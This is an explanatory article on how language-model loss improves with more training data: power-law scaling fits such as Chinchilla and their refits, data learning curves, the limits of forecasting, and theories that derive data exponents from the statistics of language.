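# Diminishing Returns from Larger Training Corpora, and What More Data Does Not Improve in Language and Code

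## How the value of more training data is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on a corpus, a large collection of prose, program code or both. A larger corpus usually makes a better model, but each addition helps less than an equal addition before it, and some behaviours barely change, or get worse, however much text developers add. People commonly call both patterns "diminishing returns".

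Measuring the value of more training data involves two separate questions: how fast the gains shrink as a corpus grows, and which behaviours depend on the structure of the data (which kinds of sequences it contains, how often, and in what form and order) rather than its volume. More text of the same kind may be worth adding if the gains shrink slowly and predictably, but it will not help much with behaviours that depend on structure. Those behaviours need different text or something other than text.

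### Tokens, prediction and loss

Most of the text in a modern corpus comes from the web. According to the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), developers usually combine snapshots of billions of web pages from the nonprofit Common Crawl with some books and Wikipedia, and filter out duplicates, boilerplate and adult material. Code comes largely from open-source projects, which already offered billions of tokens when *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the field.

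A token is the unit that a model reads and predicts, often a word or part of a word. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers breaks into 27 tokens. Current large models train on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens.

During training, the model reads a stretch of the corpus and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. This process repeats for each following token, billions of times. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

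The score for a single guess is its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, because 1/8 is one half multiplied by itself three times. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and certainty costs nothing. Loss is the average surprise per token on text that was not in the training corpus:

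loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t, given the tokens before it), summed over T tokens.

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2 to four successive tokens, its loss on them is (1 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats instead; 3 bits are about 2.08 nats. A lower loss is better in either unit.

The lowest possible average loss for language is above zero because the next word of a sentence is inherently uncertain. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of an eight-horse race in which the horses' chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. A forecaster who gives every horse a 1/8 chance has a loss of 3 bits whichever horse wins. A forecaster who knows the true chances has an average loss of 2 bits, the lowest possible because the race itself is uncertain. Those 2 bits are the irreducible loss, and the first forecaster's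 additional 1 bit is excess loss. Records of past races could remove only the excess loss.

Two models' losses are comparable only if both models split text into the same tokens and are tested on the same text. Allamanis and colleagues report that code is easier than prose for a simple model to predict, so a lower loss on code than on prose does not mean the model has learned code better.

Average loss can also hide large improvements on rare constructions. Suppose a construction determines one token in 10,000, and more training cuts the surprise on that token from 10 bits to 1. The model's handling of the construction has gone from very poor to competent, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0009 bits per token. Researchers therefore also test individual behaviours directly. For example, they use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single detail that makes one of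 them ungrammatical.

### Three kinds of model

The evidence on data comes from three generations of language model, and the differences between them affect how far a finding carries over.

An n-gram model is essentially a table of counts. The trigram version (n = 3) estimates the probability of a word from the two words before it, by dividing the number of times all three occurred in sequence by the number of times the first two did. However, most possible sequences never appear in the training text. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words with a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million different word pairs and 7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of four. A four-word model trained on Shakespeare has only seven possible continuations for "It cannot be". Smoothing methods assign some probability to sequences that never occurred, but the model still cannot use its counts for one word to estimate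 probabilities for a similar word.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far, called the hidden state. At each step it combines the current token with the previous hidden state to compute a new one, then uses that to predict the next token. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, this removes the fixed window of the n-gram model, because the hidden state can in principle hold information from the start of the sequence. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a variant designed to retain information for longer.

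The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models, computes a weight for every earlier token in its context each time it makes a prediction. This operation, called attention, lets it draw on those tokens directly instead of relying on a running summary, so it can use a verb thirty words back as easily as the neighbouring word. Some attention components specialise during training, for example in linking a direct object to its verb. Contexts now run to tens or hundreds of thousands of words.

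The design of a model can matter as much as its data. Jurafsky and Martin trained three n-gram models on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. They reported perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss. Converted to loss, their results are about 9.9 bits per word for a model that ignores context, 7.4 bits for one that uses the preceding word, and 6.8 bits for one that uses the preceding two.

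### Pretraining, post-training and repeated text

Modern models are first pretrained to predict the next token on a huge corpus, then post-trained in several stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses from which people or another model have accepted one and rejected the other. A further stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. Instruction tuning may involve hundreds of thousands of examples, a tiny amount compared with a pretraining corpus, yet it can change a model's behaviour a lot. Diminishing returns from larger corpora concern pretraining, but most users only use models after post-training.

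"More data" is also ambiguous, because it can mean more unique tokens or more training tokens, including repeats. A model trained on four passes over a corpus of 1 billion unique tokens has trained on 4 billion tokens, three quarters of them repeats. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size and amount of data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the most widely used one assumes every token is new. High-quality text is now scarce enough that this assumption is often false.

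### The data learning curve

The cleanest way to measure the effect of more data is with a data learning curve. A researcher fixes the model's design, size and training settings, then draws samples of 1, 10 and 100 units from one corpus. The researcher trains a fresh copy of the model on each sample and tests all three copies on the same unseen text. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference in the results comes from the amount of data. The curve can also track one part of the loss. For example, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) examines how predictions from contexts of different lengths improve as the data grows.

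In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) trained a series of models with the design of GPT-2, an early transformer, on samples of speech addressed to children. The samples ranged from 0.5 million to 24 million words, and the largest was roughly what a child has heard by the age of three. Frank trained each model until it stopped improving. The models showed constant proportional returns, meaning that each multiplication of the data by a given factor removed about the same share of the excess loss.

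Returns diminish in absolute terms even when each tenfold increase in data reduces excess loss by the same proportion. If each increase halves an excess loss that starts at 2 bits, the successive gains are 1 bit, 0.5 bits and 0.25 bits, and each takes ten times as much data as the one before.

Children, unlike models, appear to learn more from each hour of speech as they get older. Frank used parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese to estimate how strongly learning speeds up with age. On his scale, an exponent of 1 means that every hour of speech counts the same, and the estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. This evidence is a statistical fit rather than an experiment, and children's brains mature while models' networks do not. Still, the comparison suggests that gains do not shrink for everything that learns from speech.

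A data learning curve is easy to confuse with a training curve, which plots one model's loss during one run. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that training curves typically bend early in the run, when improvement slows abruptly. That bend reflects the progress of training. A model measured a tenth of the way through a long run may score worse than one trained to completion on a tenth of the data, because its training is unfinished. Frank computed both kinds of curve and found no acceleration in either.

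Testing only a small model can also make more data look less useful than it is. Lovelace and colleagues divide loss into three parts: one from the unpredictability of language, one from a model too small to represent all the patterns, and one from too little data. When the loss curve for a small model goes flat, the model's size may be the cause, and a larger model might have kept improving on the same text. To separate the three parts, they trained hundreds of models on a grid of settings: 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, and up to 16 passes over the data.

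Such experiments cost too much to repeat at the scale of the largest models. The cheaper option is to compare models that have already been released. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) does this systematically, using standard benchmark scores and checking its predictions against models released later. These comparisons are weaker evidence about data in particular, because a developer may change the number of parameters, the size of the corpus, the quality of the text and the post-training all at once between releases, and any of these changes could account for a better score.

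In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added controlled amounts of noise to training data and found that loss changed predictably with data quality, and that cleaner data could substitute for a substantially larger model. For closed models, outsiders do not know what the training corpus contains. Jurafsky and Martin also describe contamination, which occurs when a web crawl collects public test questions that then become part of the training data. A bigger crawl might then raise a score because it contains more of the answers.

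### Four outcomes under one name

People use "diminishing returns" to describe four shapes of data learning curve. The table gives invented scores for each shape, on a test where guessing gets 50%.

| Outcome | 1 unit of data | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady gains that shrink | 60% | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| Plateau | 60% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| No response | 50% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
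| Decline | 60% | 72% | 68% | 61% |

Adding training data normally keeps reducing loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The remaining question is whether the next improvement is worth its cost.

A plateau occurs when adding data used to improve results but no longer does. Word counts show one way this happens. In 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, the word "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, which gives a probability of 0.66. Ten times as many sentences from the same source would hardly change that figure. "Lunch" follows "want" only five times, and that estimate could easily double or halve in a larger sample. A model can therefore stop improving on frequent patterns while it still has plenty to learn about rare ones. Some plateaus are caused by the test rather than the model, because a perfect score cannot rise and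 small gains will not show up on a test with few items.

A behaviour shows no response if it stays the same at every corpus size measured. A trigram model, for example, cannot learn to match a verb to a subject five words back, however much text it is trained on, because it predicts each word from only the two before it. In a neural network, a more likely cause is that the corpus lacks the relevant sequences, and ten times as much of the same kind of text may lack them too. But a behaviour that stays flat over a narrow range of corpus sizes may start to change at larger ones, so researchers need to test a wide range before they can rule out an effect.

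Decline means that results get worse as training data is added. The best-measured cases involve repetition. Lovelace and colleagues found that loss on new text can rise after many passes over the same data, that larger models reach this point sooner, and that each extra pass does more damage than the last. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports a similar pattern for German, French and Swahili text mixed into a larger corpus. When the pool of text in the target language was small and the mixture drew on it heavily, the models overfitted, fitting the sentences in the pool at the expense of new ones. With a large pool, the loss kept falling. Neither result implies that fresh text does harm. Fresh text can make a behaviour worse only if it contains the wrong pattern. For example, a model trained on more published code can get better at predicting the common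 mistakes in it, and so reproduce them.

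## The power law: why each doubling of data buys less

Gains that shrink steadily usually follow a power law. Whenever the corpus grows by a given factor, the part of the loss that comes from limited data falls by the same percentage. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) introduced the most widely used version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from over 400 training runs.

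### What each term means

The three terms match the three parts into which Lovelace and colleagues divided the loss. E is the irreducible loss, the model-size term A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the data term B/D^b is the loss due to limited training data.

The 2022 runs mostly used unrepeated text, so a longer run meant both more text and more parameter updates. The data term does not separate their effects.

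The data exponent, b, sets how fast the data term shrinks. With b = 0.28, ten times as many tokens multiply the term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52. Twice as many tokens multiply it by about 0.82, so each doubling removes about 18% of what remains of it. If b were 1, each doubling would remove half. In theory, the best possible exponent for this kind of training is 0.5, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged developers to look for methods that come closer to it. The low value is due in large part to the statistics of language.

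### From Hestness to Hoffmann

Joel Hestness and colleagues published the first large study of these curves in 2017, using LSTMs and other networks on various tasks. According to *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), the study found that only changing the task altered the exponent much. Other choices, such as training settings, altered only the multiplier (B in the formula above). A lower multiplier means a lower loss at every corpus size, but the next doubling still removes the same percentage.

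In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted loss as a function of model size and data together. Their plots show loss falling in straight lines, but both axes are logarithmic, so each further 10% cut in loss multiplies the required resources by the same factor. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls the apparent absence of diminishing returns in these plots deceptive.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice that turned out to be wrong. They said a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one fixed training schedule for every model. This meant that the losses for small amounts of data came from unfinished runs, so they were points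 on a training curve rather than a data learning curve. Later studies found further causes, including how each team counted parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises these disputes and confirms Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 advice.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The formula attributes the improvement to the extra data, which cuts the data term from 0.25 nats to 0.16. The smaller model raises the size term to 0.08 nats, but total excess loss still falls from about 0.30 nats to about 0.25.

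### What ten times more data buys

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. At 10 billion tokens, the data term is 410.7/(10^10)^0.28 = 410.7/631, or 0.65 nats. It falls to 0.34 at 100 billion tokens and 0.18 at a trillion.

Doubling a corpus of 10 billion tokens therefore lowers the loss by about 0.11 nats. Doubling a corpus of a trillion tokens lowers it by about 0.03 nats and takes a hundred times as much additional text, so the average reduction per added token is less than 1/300 as large.

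These constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph, then refitted the same formula. They got a data exponent of 0.3658 and a B of 2085.43. The results differ partly because the 2022 paper rounded its exponent to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source files, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also differ because the 2022 fitting program stopped before finding the best constants. The original fit implied that the best use of computing power was about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla had used 20. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the 2022 paper.

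The table shows the data term, in nats, under each set of constants.

| Fit | Data exponent | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| The same, before rounding | 0.2849 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3658 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

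Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text with the published constants and under 7 times as much with the refitted ones. Even so, going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.048 nats under the refitted constants, compared with 0.085 under the published ones, because less of the loss is left for more data to remove. The refit also puts the irreducible loss higher, at 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model like Chinchilla, the two formulas predict similar total losses, 1.94 and 1.97, and differ mainly in how much of that loss more data could still remove.

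### Newer fits and the limits of forecasting

The formula's constants are still unsettled. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to two newer collections of training runs and got data exponents of 0.24 and 0.31. They found that the formula works well in the middle of the range but errs when a model is very large or very small for its data. On their own collection, its average error was about 0.8% for held-out runs within the measured range and 5.2% for much larger runs. At a loss of 2 nats, a 5% error is 0.1 nats, which is more than the predicted gain from increasing the data from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens.

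Their remedy is to let model size and data interact, as Kaplan's formula did:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1, this is the 2022 formula. The best fits to the two collections had k between 0.31 and 0.45, and the error in predicting much larger runs on the paper's own collection fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Letting k vary made little difference on a set of code runs or on the original 2022 data, where k was 0.77 to 0.90.

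The new formula also lowered the estimated irreducible loss on one collection from 0.45 nats to 0.03. Videau and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that loss can fall almost to zero. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the results are consistent with either a high floor or a low one that the loss approaches slowly. Estimates of how much additional data could help depend heavily on where the floor is, and fitting small runs more carefully will not locate it.

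The formula may be too simple in another way. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared it with more flexible statistical methods on 245 data points from the 2022 study. The flexible methods predicted held-out points better, and the results suggest that the data exponent varies with model size.

Even with the right formula, several sets of constants can fit the same runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published collections of runs, then searched for other constants that matched the measurements at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in each collection, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, even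 two fits within 1% of the best possible one gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

The power law is a good guide to runs somewhat larger than those already measured, but a forecast for a run hundreds of times larger needs a wide error range. The fits still agree that returns diminish, since every data exponent is far below 1.

### When the model is too small

Adding data leaves the model-size term unchanged. With the published 2022 constants, that term is about 0.35 nats for a model with 1 billion parameters. The model's total excess loss falls from 1.00 nats at 10 billion tokens to 0.53 at a trillion, and would approach 0.35 with unlimited text.

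At a trillion tokens, unlimited extra text would therefore lower this model's loss by at most 0.18 nats. Making the model ten times larger, with no new text, would lower it by 0.19. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to the aperture of a telescope and data to exposure time. Either a wider aperture or a longer exposure can bring out finer detail.

The 2022 formula probably understates this limit. It adds the two terms separately, so a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau and colleagues found that extra data helps larger models more, and that increasing data and model size together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. A small model therefore gets less from extra text than the formula predicts.

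Benchmark scores can flatten early too. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 billion to 320 billion tokens of educational web text. They tested the models on six sets of questions about common sense and science. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, but the next doubling added less than one percentage point. The largest model kept improving for longer and levelled off by 320 billion tokens. Gains became very small beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

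The power law alone does not predict such a sharp slowdown. With the 2022 constants, going from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.17 nats, and going to 160 billion lowers it by another 0.06. If accuracy rose linearly as loss fell, the last doubling would have added about two points. This check is rough because the constants come from different text, but it suggests that part of the plateau comes from how accuracy responds to loss, and that the model was probably still getting better at predicting text.

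Qi and colleagues then trained the 1-billion-parameter models further on mathematical text before instruction-tuning them on mathematics problems. They sampled 16 answers to each new problem and graded the most common one. Accuracy rose from 8% for the model pretrained on 20 billion tokens to 15% at 80 billion, but only to 17% at 320 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the scores, but they still plateaued.

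On other kinds of reasoning, more pretraining eventually seemed to do slight harm. After reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on 160 billion tokens reached 31.6% accuracy on these tasks, while the one pretrained on 320 billion reached 29.9%. This drop of less than two points is weak evidence of harm, but fairly good evidence that the extra 160 billion tokens did not help.

A larger model could still benefit from the additional data. After instruction tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on 80 billion tokens scored 13% on mathematics, slightly below the smaller model. With 160 billion tokens, it scored 26%, while the smaller one scored 14%. The smooth formula for loss gives no reason to expect a jump that large. The study covers no model above 4 billion parameters, so its threshold of 80 to 160 tokens per parameter may not hold for much larger ones.

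*EvoLM* also shows that unfinished runs can be misleading. Qi and colleagues compared a model trained to completion on 40 billion tokens with a snapshot taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run. The two scored almost identically on the general questions. After instruction tuning, the completed model solved 18% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark within 16 attempts, compared with 9% for the snapshot.

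### Knowledge needs parameters, code needs tokens

The loss in the formula is an average over many kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that such averages give clean trends but hide differences between kinds of text. The best balance between model size and data can also depend on what a developer wants the model to do.

Roberts and colleagues tested whether factual questions and code need different balances of model size and training data. Within each of several computing budgets, they trained models of different sizes, giving the smaller models more tokens so that every run used about the same amount of computing. The models ranged from 40 million to 8 billion parameters. For each of 19 test sets, the researchers then found the model size that gave the correct answers the highest probability. The best models for factual questions were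 larger, and trained on fewer tokens, than the best models for code. The pattern held on test sets that the researchers had set aside to check it.

One possible explanation was the training mix, which contained about 58% fact-rich documents and 20% code. At the smallest computing budget, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80%, and the share of fact-rich text from 22% to 85%. The best model size rose with the share of relevant text, so code had seemed to need more tokens partly because it was a small share of the original mix. But when the shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code. The researchers suggest that facts take more parameters to store because they are harder to compress than code.

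This fits an earlier result from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained models on code alone and found that the best parameter and token counts grew in nearly the same way as for web text, with slightly more of the growth going to parameters.

The exact optimum is less certain than the direction of the difference. Roberts and colleagues located each optimum by fitting a parabola, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in that method. They also varied the mix only at the smallest budget. Still, switching the test text between general web text and code changed the estimated best model size by over 30% at the smallest budget and by over 10% at the three largest. A developer who chooses a model's size by its average loss on web text may therefore choose the wrong size for a coding model.

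### Worse than the law predicts

In November 2024, news reports described disappointing results from the next generation of large models. In the Econlib blog post *the importance of diminishing returns*, the economist Scott Sumner took the reports as support for his scepticism. He argued that someone who has absorbed 10 good economics textbooks would not learn ten times as much by reading 100 more.

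The independent writer Gwern replied in the comments that AI researchers already knew this in detail: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had used the power laws to plan their models, so they expected gains to shrink. It would be surprising if a model did worse than the power law predicted. Gwern makes the same distinction in a short note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the laws are useful because they make progress predictable despite diminishing returns.

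Sumner's textbook example is consistent with the power law. With the 2022 constants, the formula predicts that ten times as much text removes just under half of the data term, which is a severe diminishing return.

Gwern listed several possible explanations for a disappointing model. Training may have become unstable, or the computing budget may have grown too little for a large gain. The model may predict text worse than expected. It may also predict text as well as expected but fail to improve on benchmarks, or improve on benchmarks without seeming more useful to users. Only a loss higher than forecast would contradict the power law, and it would have to be much higher, because equally good fits can give very different forecasts. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) reports worse performance than the usual power law predicts when the training text is highly redundant.

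## How the statistics of language set the rate and the floor

Fitting a power law to training runs gives a data exponent but does not explain its value. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart predict the exponent from two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable given more of the preceding text. Their central idea is that a larger corpus lets a model use words from further back.

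### From correlations to a data exponent

Two tokens correlate at distance n if they occur exactly n tokens apart more often, or less often, than chance would produce. "Umbrella" might appear five tokens after "rain" more often than the separate frequencies of the two words suggest. Cagnetta and colleagues compute this difference for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary and reduce the resulting table to one number, the strength of its strongest pattern. That strength falls with distance as a power law (∝ means "is proportional to"):

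correlation strength ∝ n^(−β)

A finite corpus blurs these correlations. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2), for the same reason that a pollster must question four times as many people to halve the margin of error. A model cannot learn from a real correlation that is weaker than this noise. The usable context, n*, is the distance at which the signal and the noise are equally strong:

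n*^(−β) ∝ P^(−1/2), so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The other half of the theory concerns uncertainty. Let H(n) be the average surprise of a perfect predictor that sees only the last n tokens. It falls as n grows and approaches a floor, H(∞), which is the irreducible loss:

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

A model that can use only n* tokens cannot do better than H(n*). Putting the two results together gives the excess loss:

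excess loss ∝ n*^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). Extra text helps most when distant context removes a lot of uncertainty (a large γ) and correlations fade slowly (a small β).

The last step assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its usable context well. If the loss from poor use of those tokens shrinks more slowly than P^(−γ/(2β)), it determines how fast the total loss falls, and the exponent is smaller. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen in shallow networks and in n-gram models, whose counts are too sparse to capture every correlation that the corpus reveals.

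### Measurements on two corpora

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not obtain γ by counting, because almost every long context occurs only once, so they trained models on larger and larger samples and recorded the loss at each context length. For short contexts, the loss stopped changing as the samples grew. Because a model's loss cannot fall below H(n), they took these settled values as estimates of H(n).

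| | TinyStories | WikiText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Text needed to double the usable context | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Text needed to halve the excess loss | about 42 times | about 136 times |

The last two rows follow from the first three. On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text (2^(2 × 0.88)) and removes only about 20% of the excess loss (2^(−0.325) is 0.80). Halving the excess loss requires a context about 8.4 times as long, and therefore about 42 times as much text. On WikiText, halving it requires a context nearly 14 times as long.

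Small errors in the exponent greatly change these multiples. Within the stated uncertainty, halving the excess loss could take 33 to 56 times as much text on TinyStories and 65 to about 390 times as much on WikiText.

Both corpora are in English, but slow decay with distance seems to be common to many languages. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) compared how well language models predicted a word after intact context and after the same words scrambled. The benefit of the original order fell roughly in proportion to 1/distance in ten written and spoken corpora from six language families. This benefit is a different quantity from β, so the result supports slow decay in general but not the particular numbers for the English corpora.

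### How well the predictions held

To test the predicted exponents, Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate models on samples of different sizes, with many passes over each sample and settings tuned for the lowest loss. The resulting curves show how loss depends on the amount of data, with P counting only unique tokens. On WikiText, the predicted range was 0.116 to 0.166, and the measured range across eight sample sizes was 0.147 to 0.161. On TinyStories, the predicted range was 0.172 to 0.198. The measured range was 0.177 to 0.195 for the five smallest samples, but fell to 0.149 to 0.175 when the fit included all twelve.

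A more demanding test compares the learning curves for different context lengths. According to the theory, a token n places back becomes useful only once the corpus reaches a size proportional to n^(2β). Dividing the corpus size by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should therefore make the curves coincide. The curves for GPT-2-style models did coincide on both corpora. For a model in the style of Meta's LLaMA, they lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. This discrepancy in β remains unexplained, though that model's overall loss still fell at a rate compatible with the prediction.

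The assumption of fast learning also held where Cagnetta and colleagues could check it. In GPT-2-style models trained on TinyStories, the loss at context lengths of up to 12 tokens approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell.

Cagnetta and colleagues ran the full tests only on transformers. For Mamba, a network without attention, and infini-gram, an n-gram method, they checked only that γ came out the same. The usable context reached a few tens of tokens, enough for a few sentences, and both it and the corpora were tiny by the standards of current models.

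Extrapolating from tens of tokens to thousands is risky because β may not stay constant. On WikiText, correlations decayed in two stages, and the estimate of β uses only the first 32 tokens. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that correlations between characters in web text similarly weakened steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters, then very slowly, and were still detectable thousands of characters apart. If tokens behave the same way, the usable context could grow faster in very large corpora than the theory's small-scale fit implies.

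Another weakness is that Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the measured exponents to total loss, although the theory describes excess loss. In effect, they assumed that the floor is negligible, and they estimated γ in the same way. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov show that leaving out the floor can make a fitted exponent less than half its proper value. The predicted and measured exponents could therefore agree and both be too low, in which case halving the excess loss would take less text than the table suggests. This may partly explain why the exponents are smaller than the 0.28 to 0.37 found in fits to the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues.

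Even if the theory is right about transformers, its exponent may not be a limit for every kind of model. The theory assumes, plausibly, that a network cannot learn from distant words until pairwise correlations rise above the noise. But convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detector at every position, do better than this assumption allows on simple artificial languages with a nested structure. Cagnetta and colleagues take this as a hint that an undiscovered class of architectures and learning methods might have a larger exponent on real language, and so gain more from every doubling of the same corpus.

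### Power laws without power laws in the text

The theory traces a power law in the loss to power laws in the text. Other explanations trace it to the very uneven frequencies of words and facts. But several recent results show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks instead of the next word in language. They joined about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 lines and generated sequences by moving from point to point, choosing each line with equal probability. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the correlations between them follow a power law. The loss still fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of about 0.75. The power law fitted the losses with about one twenty-fourth of the squared error of an exponential curve.

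They then moved from random walks towards real language in steps, training two-layer transformers on text generated by a model that uses only the preceding token, then on text generated by small transformers, and finally on real web text. The data exponent stayed close to 0.5 throughout. This is hard to explain with the theory of usable context, because a longer context cannot help when each token depends only on the one before, yet the exponent was about the same as for real language. However, the models had contexts of only 50 or 100 tokens, so they had little opportunity to benefit from distant words. Different mechanisms might also happen to produce similar exponents.

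A possible source of such power laws is the last step of a language model. A function called softmax converts a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, into probabilities. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model has to spread its scores far apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, show that this gets slower and slower. If s is the spread of the scores, the loss falls as 1/s, so the slope that drives each update shrinks as 1/s². With t for training time:

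rate of growth of s ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3) and excess loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

The only requirement on the text is that the next token is often nearly certain. The rule applies from the point where the model's predictions become sharp until they are almost as sharp as the true probabilities. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax functions inside attention.

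In a single pass over a corpus, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent would also be 1/3. Halving the excess loss would then take 8 times as many tokens, rather than 42 or 136. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, note that 1/3 lies between the original and refitted exponents for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. They also measured exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 over the course of training in four models from the open Pythia family. In their view, the type of text changes the power law's multiplier but not its exponent.

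The same research group explains the model-size term in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). A model represents each token with a few thousand numbers at most, far fewer than the words and concepts it has to distinguish. It fits them in by letting their representations overlap, which is called superposition, and the overlaps cause errors. In a small artificial model with strong superposition, doubling the width (how many numbers represent each token) roughly halved the loss, whether the frequencies of the concepts followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. Four families of real language models behaved almost the same way, with an exponent of 0.91 where the theory gives 1. The study did not vary the amount of training data, so it explains why larger models help but not the data exponent.

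The rival accounts imply different ways to improve a model. If the usable context limits the model, it needs more unique text, or text whose statistics give a better exponent. Liu and Gore argue that the number of updates limits pretraining. If so, further passes over a large and varied enough corpus could keep lowering the loss.

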